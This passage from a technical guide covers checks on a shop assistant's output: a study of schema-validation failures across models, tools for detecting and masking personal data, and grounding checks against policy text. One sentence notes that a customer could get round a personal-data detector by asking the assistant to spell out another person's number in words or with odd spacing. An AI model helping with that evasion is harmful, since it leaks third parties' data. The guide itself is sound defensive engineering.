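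Many pipelines state the schema in the prompt, validate the reply and try again if it fails. Teams that use several vendors often choose this approach because it doesn't depend on a vendor-specific mode. Verma tested it in August 2026 on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, using questions from two public test sets, one general and one financial. In each run, the model identified the people, places or organisations in a question, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer, with a separate Pydantic schema for each step. When a reply failed validation, the program sent back the error and allowed up to three retries.

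The study covers 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 failed. Verma's program put each failure in one category:

| Fault | Failed attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list of the wrong length | 263 | 23.4% |
| Text that does not fit its pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| A copy of the schema instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
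| Other invalid JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

A code fence is a pair of lines, each with three backticks, that marks a block of code in Markdown, a common text format. The models' prompt included an instruction not to use one.

Failure rates ranged from 3.5% of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The overall rate was 28.2%, but it falls to 9.3% without Haiku, which produced 878 of the failures. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o had similar rates of 13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0%, but GPT-4o mini most often broke pattern rules, Sonnet 4.6 most often broke length limits, and GPT-4o most often copied the schema, so a team could not tell from the rate alone what to fix. Newer models do not always avoid code fences. Sonnet 5 used them, although Sonnet 4.6 never did.

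Only 48.0% of the fenced replies were valid after Verma removed the fences. Of the 354 that were still invalid, 327 had a length fault, 26 had a pattern fault and one lacked a field. With the fences in place, the parser stopped at the backticks, so Pydantic never checked the fields and the error message reported only invalid JSON.

Haiku fenced its first reply in all 475 steps it attempted, so every step needed at least one retry. After the first error message, 240 of the second replies were valid and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt onwards, no reply had a fence and every failure was a length fault. Of the 475 steps, 451 eventually succeeded and 24 ran out of retries on a length fault.

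In each of those 24 steps, the same field was too long in every attempt. In 23 of them, the model sent two fenced replies and received two messages about invalid JSON. Its third reply had no fence, so the next message named the length limit, but the fourth reply was still too long. The JSON errors hid the length error at first, but that probably does not fully explain the failures, because the limits were in the prompt from the start and the model exceeded them again after a message named them. Verma did not test whether an earlier message about length would have made these steps succeed. The section on re-asking covers what such a message should contain.

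Still, 948 of the 973 runs finished. All but one of the failed runs involved Haiku, which needed 9.36 attempts for each finished run, where three would have been enough without any failures. The other failed run came from GPT-4o mini, which kept breaking a pattern rule that the prompt had left out. The replies in finished runs fitted their schemas, but Verma did not test whether their content was right.

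The categories are somewhat uncertain. Verma labelled 100 failures by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 69. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Pydantic had measured a length fault that Verma could not confirm from the displayed text. The program had not misapplied its definitions in any of the 31. The check is better evidence that people are poor at judging length by eye than that the program sorts badly, but a second person has not yet labelled the failures.

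### Three rules for the shop's format check

**Strip wrappers, validate again and record both results.** This function does so for code fences:

```python
import re
from pydantic import ValidationError

FENCE = re.compile(r"^\s*`{3}\w*\s*\n(.*?)\s*`{3}\s*$", re.DOTALL)

def check(text):
    fenced = FENCE.match(text)
    body = fenced.group(1) if fenced else text
    try:
        return Reply.model_validate_json(body), bool(fenced), []
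    except ValidationError as error:
        return None, bool(fenced), error.errors()
```

The check returns the reply if it is valid, and reports whether there was a fence and which faults remain. If a log records only one fault per reply, a fence can hide a length fault. When Verma gave Haiku a prompt with examples of right and wrong formatting, fenced attempts fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, while recorded length faults rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. Counting the faults hidden inside fences, the share of attempts with a length fault was 37.8% under the old prompt and 36.9% under the new one, so the recorded rise could wrongly suggest that the new prompt had made replies longer.

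A vendor's structured-output mode should make code fences, prose and copied schemas rare in the output. String length still needs a check, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists it among the rules its mode enforces. Of Verma's 1,126 failed attempts, 590 had a length fault, visible or hidden.

**Length limits are better kept separate from patterns.** Verma's pattern for identifiers ended in `{2,30}`, which capped them at 31 characters. Pydantic reported longer identifiers as pattern faults, as if they contained a forbidden character. Verma then loosened the character rule for two models. Identifiers that broke the rule by starting with a digit fell from four to none, but there were ten identifiers over the length limit, compared with four before. These numbers are small and come from separate runs, but they are consistent with the idea that a looser character rule can't fix a length fault.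 In the shop's class, `item` has a pattern for its characters and a separate `max_length`, so the error shows the right fault.

**Length limits should be based on measured lengths.** Sonnet 4.6 had 18 length faults in 178 attempts, most of them narrow misses. Eight notes were 251 to 315 characters long, and the limit was 250. When Verma rechecked the same stored replies against a schema with higher limits, all 18 passed, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. Before settling on 300 characters for `message`, the shop should collect a few hundred good replies and measure their length. If many run to 320 characters and the chat window has room for them, the limit is too low. If the window holds only 300, the limit has to stay, and the shop needs to get shorter replies from the model.

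## Finding and masking personal data

The email address in the jacket reply breaks none of the format rules, so the personal-data check has to catch it. Presidio, a widely used open-source Python toolkit, has an analyzer that finds personal data and an anonymizer that changes it.

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), a paper from Cisco, says Microsoft originally developed Presidio but credits the project to Data Privacy Stack, which now hosts the code on GitHub. An older Microsoft page lists the company's Industry Solutions Engineering team as the maintainers and says Presidio is not an official Microsoft product. Version 2.2.362 of the analyzer still came from Microsoft's repository, according to the listing for Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer package*, so teams that watch the old repository for fixes should look up the new one.

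### How the analyzer reaches a score

The analyzer runs a set of recognisers over the text. Each one returns the type of item it found, where the item starts and ends, and a score from 0 to 1.

Pattern recognisers look for a fixed form with a regular expression. That works well for email addresses, since little else contains an @ between two such strings. It works badly for payment cards, because a 16-digit order number has the same form. Recognisers for card numbers therefore add a checksum called the Luhn test:

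1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the sum is a multiple of 10.

Hsu and Berlin use 1234 5678 9012 3456 as an example of a number that fails:

```
Number     1  2  3  4    5  6  7  8    9  0  1  2    3  4  5  6
Doubled    2  2  6  4   10  6 14  8   18  0  2  2    6  4 10  6
Minus 9    2  2  6  4    1  6  5  8    9  0  2  2    6  4  1  6
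```

The last row adds up to 64. If the final digit were 2 instead of 6, the sum would be 60 and the number would pass. The common test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 has a sum of 30, so it passes.

One in ten random digit strings passes the Luhn test, so the test reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. It can also miss a leak if a model copies a customer's card number with one digit wrong, because the number fails the test but still reveals the other 15 digits. Hsu and Berlin therefore count any number that the text presents as a card number, and leave the checksum to a later step.

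Names have no fixed form, so Presidio finds them with a named-entity model, which learns from labelled text to mark the names of people and places. For national identifiers, Presidio can combine a pattern with other checks. Microsoft lists the Thai national ID, for example, as detected by pattern, context and custom logic.

Context means the words near a match. Microsoft says the analyzer includes, by default, an enhancer that raises a match's score when it finds an expected word nearby. Suppose a loose pattern for bank accounts gives any run of 8 to 17 digits a score of 0.05, and the word "account" adds 0.35. The number 20261105 would score 0.05 in "Order 20261105 has left our warehouse" and 0.40 in "We sent the refund to account 20261105". Microsoft also says the default enhancer can't use phrases, so "sort code", the British term for a bank's routing number, would not work as a context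 term.

The threshold then determines which matches count. Microsoft gives the analyzer's default as 0, which would flag both the order number and the account number. The company deepset sets it to 0.35 in the Presidio component for Haystack, its framework for language-model applications, and that would flag only the account number. A team that moves its check from one package to the other could see its false alarms change without changing any recognisers. Presidio can log how it reached each decision, so such a difference is easy to trace.

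The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has used Presidio with clients who have strict data-sharing rules. It places Presidio in its "Trial" category and warns that the tool isn't foolproof.

### What the anonymizer puts in an item's place

The anonymizer applies an operator to each item. Microsoft names replace, redact and encrypt among the built-in ones and lets developers write their own. Masking and hashing are also common. On the jacket message they would have these effects:

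| Operator | The end of the message | Can the shop get the address back? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Write to `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`. | No |
| Redact | Write to . | No |
| Mask | Write to `******@example.com`. | No, but part of it stays visible |
| Hash | Write to a fixed-length string of letters and digits. | Not directly |
| Encrypt | Write to an unreadable string. | Yes, with the key |

None of these gives the customer an address to write to, so a program should either insert the shop's address or drop the sentence. Masking is more useful for the customer's own data. For example, the customer can tell which card to check from "we refunded the card ending in 4327", which reveals little to a stranger.

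Hashing and encryption are better suited to logs. With fixed settings, a hash turns the same address into the same string every time, so staff can count how often an address leaked without reading it. But unless the hash input includes a secret value, anyone can test a guess at the original by hashing it, and a computer can hash every possible phone number.

Logs may also contain the model's reasoning, which needs the same check as the reply if anyone can read it. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares rules, a simple text classifier, GLiNER and an LLM judge for this check, measuring both the errors each one makes and the delay it adds.

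### Detectors that read the surrounding text

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model for finding personal data, in April 2026. It has 1.5 billion parameters, uses about 50 million of them for each token and can run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a token classifier, which labels every token in a text in one pass instead of writing text. For personal data, the label gives one of eight categories, such as `private_email` or `account_number`, and the token's position in the item (beginning, inside, end or single). Tokens that are not personal data get a separate label.

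Labelling each token separately could produce nonsense, such as a name that begins and never ends. The model's decoder therefore compares whole sequences. Take the name "Dana Ruiz" and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

- Dana: beginning of a name 0.6, single-word name 0.1, not personal data 0.3
- Ruiz: end of a name 0.45, not personal data 0.5

Choosing the most likely label for each word separately gives "beginning, not personal data", which breaks the rules. Among the permitted sequences, "beginning, end" is the most probable at 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, compared with 0.15 for leaving both words unmarked and 0.05 for marking only "Dana". So the decoder marks the full name. Developers can adjust its settings to favour starting and continuing items, which raises recall, or to favour leaving text unmarked, which raises precision.

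Privacy Filter relies heavily on clues in the text. OpenAI's team tested it on about 1,200 invented English examples for each of three conditions: with a phrase such as "my home landline number" before the item, with the phrase after it, and with no phrase at all. These are the shares of tokens or items it found:

| | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
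| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Postal address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

In structured output, a validator attached to a `phone` field may receive only the digits, without the field's name, which is the best clue to what they are. Developers should pass the name to the detector along with the value, or skip detection and treat everything in the field as a phone number.

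Unusual spelling and spacing also cause misses. Recall was 67.4% for numbers written out as words and 63.1% for items with odd spacing. A customer could try to get round the check by asking the assistant to write another person's number in one of these ways.

Privacy Filter's categories are fixed. A shop that wants to flag order numbers would have to train the model further. Models in the GLiNER family avoid this because the developer supplies the names of the types with each request. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, present one with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on 42 types. On the shop's reply, the call would look like this:

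```python
from gliner2 import GLiNER2

model = GLiNER2.from_pretrained("fastino/gliner2-privacy-filter-PII-multi")
found = model.extract_entities(
    reply.message,
    ["person", "email", "phone_number", "street_address"],
    threshold=0.5,
    include_spans=True,
)
```

The model allows overlapping items, so it can mark a full name and the surname within it. Its flexibility requires extra computation. Hsu and Berlin point out that popular GLiNER versions process the type names again with every text, and longer descriptions add to that work.

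A prompted language model is the most flexible detector, since the developer can describe in plain words what to look for and what to ignore. It is usually slower and more expensive than other detectors, and if it runs on another company's servers, the check sends out the data it is meant to protect. It also tends to be unreliable at giving exact positions, so programs usually have it return the text of each item and then search for that text in the reply. If the model corrects a spelling or leaves out a space, the search fails and the item stays in the reply, so the program should treat a failed search as a failed check.

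### Whose data it is

All these detectors look for types of data, so they can't distinguish the customer's own address from another customer's. This matters little on input, because a team can mask everything before it calls the model. On output, a check that flags every address also stops the assistant from confirming where it sent a return label.

The `OnlyShopEmail` validator shown earlier has this fault. If Dana logs in and asks which address the shop has for her, the correct answer fails. The shop needs a second step that compares each item with a list of values this customer may see:

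```python
def not_allowed(found, customer, shop):
    allowed = {normalise(value)
               for value in customer.contacts + shop.contacts}
    return [item for item in found
            if normalise(item.text) not in allowed]
```

The `normalise` function has to convert equivalent values to the same form, such as a phone number with and without its country code. The customer record has to come from the login, because anyone can type any name into a chat window. The comparison works better for addresses and numbers than for names, since two customers can share a name.

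*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) uses a related rule to measure how much personal data a model discloses over ten-turn conversations. It counts an item as disclosed only if the item was not already in the model's input at that turn. This suits the study, which looks for data the model memorised in training. The rule would be too lenient for the shop, because the input also contains the retrieved passages, so an address leaked from an old support ticket would not count as disclosed. The shop should exempt only data that the customer wrote or that is in the customer's own record.

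Even with that exemption, a reply can disclose personal data. Suppose a stranger asks, "Does dana.r@example.com have an open return?" and the assistant answers, "Yes, that address has one." The reply contains no new address, but it reveals information about Dana's order.

Researchers have begun to test decisions of this kind. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests whether systems can identify whose data each item is and which items the user's question requires. *ReCoPII* (2026) tests whether models can decide from context to mask an item or keep it. Its evidence is still limited, because the documents are synthetic and in Korean, and the human-checked test set has only 238 items that should be kept. Nearly all of these appear in sentences that the builders inserted, so a model might score well by recognising those sentences. For now, looking up the data in the shop's own records is a safer way to decide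 ownership.

### Placeholders that the program can reverse

A pipeline can also keep the customer's data away from the model and restore it afterwards. Suppose Dana writes "I'm Dana Ruiz, please send the label to dana.r@example.com."

1. The program replaces the items it detects and sends the model "I'm PERSON_1, please send the label to EMAIL_1." It keeps a table of the original values.
2. The model answers "Thanks, PERSON_1. The label is on its way to EMAIL_1."
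3. The program looks up both placeholders and restores the values before it displays the reply.

Microsoft calls this pseudonymisation, because anyone who keeps the linking key can recover the original. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) puts the detection and the table on the user's own device. It assumes the provider runs the model correctly but may store and analyse everything it receives, and it aims to stop the provider from linking the same person's data across sessions. It protects only the items that the detector finds, and the provider could still work out who someone is from the rest of the message.

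Reversible placeholders make the output check easier if the check runs before step 3. At that point Dana's address should still be `EMAIL_1`, so any full address in the reply is one that the input detector missed, one of the shop's own, or one from somewhere else. Retrieved documents need separate placeholders, which the program must not turn back into the original data in Dana's reply. The program also has to check that every placeholder in the reply exists in its table. A model can write `EMAIL_2` when there was only one address, and without this check the customer would see the raw placeholder.

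### What the tests found

Most tests of these detectors report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). The score is low if either is low, so a detector with 90% precision and 10% recall gets 0.18.

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built a set of 13,427 synthetic records with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages. They ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 for each language:

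| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact match | Recall on the most sensitive types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The most sensitive types of personal data include health, religion, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Neither language model is still current.

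The ranking is plausible, but the gaps on sensitive data may be too large. A language model wrote the records and may have stated a person's religion or illness more plainly than people do. Vats and colleagues acknowledge that this could have helped the language models. Privacy Filter scored 0.57 largely because of its broad category for account numbers, and it still detects religion poorly. The sensitivity levels are also uncertain. Two people who checked 510 items agreed on 90.5% of the levels, but the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

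Zaratiana and colleagues compared their model with four others on SPY, a set of legal and medical questions, using 100 documents from each field. Theirs came first with an average F1 of 0.471, and the others scored between 0.368 and 0.391. Privacy Filter found about two thirds of the items of personal data, but only about a quarter of its flags were correct.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran several tools on the same six English sets of personal data. Presidio's F1 ranged from 0.273 to 0.438, and Privacy Filter beat it on all six. GPT-4o, now an old model, did best on the medical, legal and financial sets. Uppala advises engineers to expect "false-positive rates" of 40–55% from Privacy Filter outside finance, but these figures are the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of clean replies that the check would stop.

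Hsu and Berlin used 100,000 real conversations between people and chatbots to set each detector's thresholds. For each type of data, they chose a threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations. They then measured recall at those thresholds on two synthetic benchmarks. Their own detector, with 141 million parameters, had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons. On phone numbers in AI4Privacy, one of the two benchmarks, its recall was 90.4%, below Privacy Filter's 94.8%.

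Personal data is rare in ordinary conversations, so even a low false-positive rate can make a large share of the flags wrong. Phone numbers appeared in about 410 of the 100,000 conversations (0.41%). If the Cisco detector found 90% of them, it would raise about 370 correct flags and, at the 0.1% false-positive limit, up to 100 false ones, so roughly four flags in five would be right. At a false-positive rate of 1%, false flags would outnumber correct ones by more than two to one.

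*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) reports the lowest scores. It combined ten public datasets and tested eight systems on 1,398 records. Presidio did best, with an F1 of 0.139.

### Why one tool gets so many scores

Presidio's F1 is 0.139 in one of these tests and 0.438 in another. Privacy Filter's scores vary even more:

| Data | Tested by | What counts as a match | Privacy Filter's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDACT | Vats and colleagues | Exact item | 0.171 |
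| REDACT | Vats and colleagues | Any overlap | 0.512 |
| SPY, medical | Zaratiana and colleagues | Exact item | 0.386 |
| SPY, medical | Uppala | Exact item | 0.464 |
| SPY | de Bourcy and colleagues | Each token | 0.545 |
| AI4Privacy | Uppala | Exact item | 0.855 |
| PII-Masking-300k | de Bourcy and colleagues | Each token | 0.960 |

Presidio and the benchmark Jha used cover different types of data. Of the 3,383 items in the test, 873 are accounting labels from company filings, such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data and which Presidio doesn't look for. Without them, Presidio's recall would rise from 12.7% to about 17%. Jha also reports that Presidio doesn't cover international bank account numbers (IBANs), but Uppala lists an IBAN recogniser among Presidio's built-in ones. Jha's table for matching each tool's types with the benchmark's may therefore have discarded some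 correct detections.

SPY's labels cover only personal data about the person asking the question. Marking the name of the asker's doctor therefore counts as an error, although a hospital might want that name marked. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on 1% of SPY's training examples, its F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.879, and with 10% it reached 0.962. The model can't have learned much about names or addresses in general from so few examples, so it probably learned which data SPY labels.

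A detector's score depends on how the benchmark matches its output to the labels. In an example from OpenAI's model card, Privacy Filter marks "12 3rd St." as the address in "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", including the full stop. If a benchmark's label ended before the full stop, exact matching would record both a false alarm and a miss. Matching by overlap would count the address as correct, but it would also accept a detector that marked only "Dana" in "Dana Ruiz" and left the surname in the text.

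The shop should choose the rule that fits its on-fail action. If it blocks any reply in which the check finds another customer's data, it should count replies, because the boundaries don't matter. If it masks items and delivers the rest, it should count the characters of personal data left visible.

**Disputed labels.** Hsu and Berlin had GPT-5 Mini relabel two benchmarks using detailed written definitions. In AI4Privacy, "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was originally labeled as containing a passport number, but the new labels omit this because nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Even with the same outputs and threshold, the Cisco detector's recall for social security numbers was 92.3% under the new labels and 23.7% under the old ones.

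The new labels are open to dispute. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the labels that Hsu and Berlin had removed and agreed with the removal in 68% and 72% of cases. The Cisco detector was also trained on labels that follow the same definitions as the new ones, although it still had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the old definitions.

OpenAI's team found faults in PII-Masking-300k as well. A language model reviewed items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled, and judged that about 10,000 of them should have been labelled. People checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them. No longer counting those items as errors raised Privacy Filter's precision from 94.0% to 96.8%. The team tried the same review on items that Privacy Filter had missed, but people agreed with the language model in only 85% of cases, so the team corrected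 only the apparent false positives.

Synthetic data can also lower a detector's score for correctly rejecting invalid numbers. Hsu and Berlin quote a German sentence from AI4Privacy that gives a card number as 6518154446209804. Its Luhn sum is 76, which is not a multiple of 10, so no real card has that number, and a recogniser that enforces the checksum will miss it. This may partly explain why Presidio found none of the 23 card items in Jha's test, which draws on other datasets from the same publisher. REDACT counts masks such as "[NAME]" as items to detect, although an output check should let them pass.

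Claims about languages also need care. Uppala reports that Privacy Filter almost completely fails on Arabic and Cyrillic script, with F1 scores of 0.04 and 0.03. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic personal data, recall was 85.6% for Arabic and 89.0% for Russian. Uppala tested on names in general Persian and Ukrainian text, whereas Privacy Filter is meant to mark only private individuals. A shop with Ukrainian customers can't tell from either result how well the filter would work on its customers' data.

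The shop will learn more from a few hundred of its own replies than from any of these scores. It should label each item as allowed or not allowed for that customer, and include plenty of replies with no personal data. Half of the 100 Russian test dialogues in *GLiNER Guard* (2026) contain no personal data, so they show how often a detector raises a false alarm. The shop can also use the labelled replies to train a detector. In Uppala's tests, an older multilingual model overtook Privacy Filter after training on about 500 examples of general English text, or about 1,000 medical ones.

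### Details that identify someone together

Suppose the assistant tells a customer, "Someone else in Ashford had the same trouble with the zip on her wedding dress last week, and we refunded her." The sentence contains no name, number or address. But if 400 of the shop's customers live in Ashford and one in 200 of them bought a wedding dress, only two people fit. Knowing that it happened last week probably narrows that to one, and a neighbour may know who she is.

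*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) calls such details quasi-identifiers, which may not identify anyone alone but narrow the possibilities when combined. The paper distinguishes them from direct identifiers, such as an email address, and from confidential attributes, such as an illness. A detector could flag "Ashford" as a place, but flagging every town would also block ordinary answers about delivery. It would still leave the dress and the date.

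Details that together identify a person can also be spread across several replies. One reply might mention the person's town, the next a dress and a third a refund, and each would pass the check on its own. *CAMP* (2026) notes that Presidio and several research systems mask one turn at a time, so they miss exposure that builds up over a conversation. To catch it, a check has to look at all the replies so far.

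An LLM judge can consider the details together, and *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests how well such detectors recover groups of them. But the judge would also need to know what the reader already knows, and no database records what the neighbour knows. Restricting what the model can see before it writes is more dependable. If the search step fetches only the shop's public documents and the customer's own records, the assistant never sees the other woman's refund.

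## Checking statements against source documents

A model can misreport a document even when it has the right one in its prompt. Suppose the shop's returns policy reads: "We accept returns within 30 days of delivery. Sale items cannot be returned." The assistant had this passage and still wrote, "You can return your sale jacket within 60 days." A grounding check looks for such errors in five steps:

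1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Find the passage in the source that bears on each claim.
3. Score how well the passage supports the claim.
4. Combine the scores into one for the whole answer.
5. Compare that score with a threshold.

### Splitting the answer and finding the passages

The jacket sentence contains two claims: the customer can return the jacket, and the window is 60 days. The next sentence, "Questions?", contains none. *DecMetrics* (2025) filters out statements that no source could confirm, such as examples and hypotheticals, because counting them as unsupported would penalise good answers.

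The simplest splitter treats each sentence as one claim, which goes wrong when a sentence contains a pronoun. Take the answer "Your jacket was in the sale. It can come back within 30 days." On its own, the second sentence agrees with the first line of the policy, so it passes although it is wrong. Rewriting each claim so that it stands alone fixes this, as in "The sale jacket can come back within 30 days." *DecMetrics* uses a language model to do the rewriting. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that links a pronoun to the thing named most recently. In the answer "Your jacket was in the sale, but the belt wasn't. Sorry, it can't come back," that rule would take "it" to mean the belt, and the check would flag a correct answer.

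A checker can wrongly reject or wrongly accept a sentence that is only partly supported. The return policy supports only the first half of "You can return your coat within 30 days, and we pay the postage." Google's grounding service counts such a sentence as unsupported. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the opposite error, in which the verifier accepted a complex statement on partial evidence when the splitter left it whole. Splitting the sentence in two avoids both problems and shows which half lacks support.

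But splitting too finely removes context. From "You can return your coat if it wasn't in the sale", a splitter could wrongly extract "You can return your coat." *The Warrant Gap* (2026) counters this by requiring a word-for-word quotation from the evidence that supports the whole claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting helps only if each part gets its own evidence and a reliable verdict. For answers as short as the shop's, it is reasonable to start by checking whole sentences, with pronouns replaced by the nouns they refer to.

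The check then has to find the right passage. Most tools split the source into chunks and fetch the ones most similar to the claim. If each chunk is one sentence and the check fetches only one, it may compare "You can return your sale jacket within 30 days" with the first line of the policy and miss the exclusion. For a policy this short, the check should use the full text.

### Combining the scores

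Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, gives a strict way to combine scores. For each sentence, take the passage that supports it best. Then take the sentence with the weakest support:

support(answer) = min over sentences *r* of ( max over passages *d* of *P*(*d* supports *r*) )

Suppose an answer's four sentences score 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10. The minimum is 0.10, so the answer fails at a threshold of 0.5. The average is 0.71, so the answer would pass if the check used that instead. A customer can lose money over a single wrong sentence, which is a reason to use the minimum.

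Scoring an answer by its minimum sentence score makes false alarms more likely in long answers. If a check wrongly flags 5% of good sentences, and its errors are independent, it will flag a good ten-sentence answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### Matching numbers and names

The cheapest scoring method looks for the claim's numbers and names in the source. For numbers, Jia and colleagues divide the values the two texts share by all the values in either:

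overlap = |*N*(claim) ∩ *N*(passage)| ÷ |*N*(claim) ∪ *N*(passage)|

The jacket sentence contains 60 and the policy contains 30, so the overlap is 0 ÷ 2 = 0, and the check flags the sentence. If the assistant had written 30 days, the overlap would be 1 and the sentence would pass, even though the shop doesn't take back sale jackets. The formula also ignores what a number refers to. If the policy also provided for refunds within 14 days, a correct "30 days" and a wrong "14 days" would both score one half. For names, the same paper uses an exact match or, if there is none, the share of words in common.

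Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, also check whether the value stands beside the expected label. Their example for an invoice total gives an exact match a weight of 0.30, the label 0.40, a valid format 0.15 and a plausible range 0.15. On the shop's 60 days, the score would be

0.30 × 0 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.30

because 60 is a plausible whole number but appears nowhere in the policy. The paper also accepts near matches when the formatting differs. For numbers this is risky, since "60 days" and "30 days" have six of their seven characters in common. In the paper's own test, matching worked far better on text written from structured records than on summaries or answers to questions. The shop could use it for the `return_window_days` field, but the `message` needs a method that takes account of the wording.

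### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. In a toy embedding, two numbers might represent the topic and a third the length of the return window. "Returns within 30 days" could then be (5, 5, 1) and "returns within 60 days" (5, 5, 2). Their similarity is 52 ÷ √(51 × 54), or about 0.99, because the topic entries match and are larger than the window entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and none of them stands for a number of days, but the effect is similar.

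Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well 13 embedding models capture numbers. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in a number. A model succeeded if it placed the question closer to the answer that met the condition. Average accuracy was 54%, and 52.5% on two-digit whole numbers like 30 and 60, while guessing would give 50%. Deng and colleagues think the main reason is that training rewards similarity between whole sentences and neglects details. Their task required comparing sizes, which is harder than noticing that two numbers differ, so it may overstate the problem for the shop. But Sinha also found that embeddings easily detected answers swapped in from other questions and failed on subtle errors written by ChatGPT. Embeddings are useful for finding the relevant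 passage, but a poor basis for deciding whether it supports the statement.

### Entailment models and small verifiers

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A grounding check enters the passage first and the claim second, and uses the probability of "implies" as the support score. The check should fail both the 60-day sentence, which the policy contradicts, and "We close on New Year's Day", which the policy neither implies nor contradicts.

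Entailment models can also accept a claim that shares no numbers with the source. If customers have 30 days to return a purchase, then "You can return the coat on day 20" follows, but number matching would flag it. *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin et al., 2024) uses compact, openly available entailment models to check grounding and trace unsupported statements to particular passages, without a large language model.

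Several groups have trained small models to check claims against documents. The best known is MiniCheck. According to *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), its 7-billion-parameter version is a small language model fine-tuned on 14,000 human-written entailment examples and 21,000 synthetic ones from a much larger model. Alternatives include AlignScore, FactCG, whose makers used knowledge graphs to improve the training data, and ClearCheck, which was trained on several tasks at once, according to *InFi-Check* (2026). Vectara's HHEM, one of the detectors that produced many false alarms in the chatbot test described earlier, also takes a source and a text and returns a score from 0 to 1.

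These models are fast and cheap to run, but they have weaknesses. *PremiseCheck* (2026) points out that MiniCheck takes no question as input. If a customer asks "Can I return a sale jacket?" and the assistant answers "Yes, within 30 days", the verifier receives only the answer, which agrees with the policy, and can't check whether it applies to sale items. The pipeline therefore has to rewrite the answer as a full statement first. *ThinknCheck* (2026) notes that MiniCheck struggles when a verdict takes several steps, and presents a model with 1 billion parameters that writes out short reasoning before giving a verdict. MiniCheck also did worse on financial documents until *FISCAL* (2025) retrained it on such material, so a shop with unusual policies should test it on them.

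### Token-level detectors

Token-level detectors score each token of an answer, so they can show which words are wrong instead of only judging the whole sentence. Privacy Filter does much the same for personal data. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) joins the source, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens, then estimates for each token of the answer the probability that the source does not support it. It was trained on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 answers in which people marked the unsupported words, for example "highest 75%" where the source had "lowest 75%".

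Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the jacket sentence:

| You | can | return | your | sale | jacket | within | 60 | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

LettuceDetect joins neighbouring tokens that score above 0.5 into a span, so it would mark "60 days". It would leave "can return" unmarked, although those words are also wrong because sale items are excluded. A program that corrected only the marked words would still mislead the customer.

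The original models have 150 million and 396 million parameters and check about 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. Later versions cover seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) detects unsupported tokens by measuring how strongly the retrieved documents influence each one. A token that repeats something from earlier in the answer may depend on the documents only indirectly, so the method also traces the documents' influence through the preceding tokens. It uses the model's internal representations, which a company can't see if it calls a vendor's model over the internet.

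### LLM judges and the yes-or-no score

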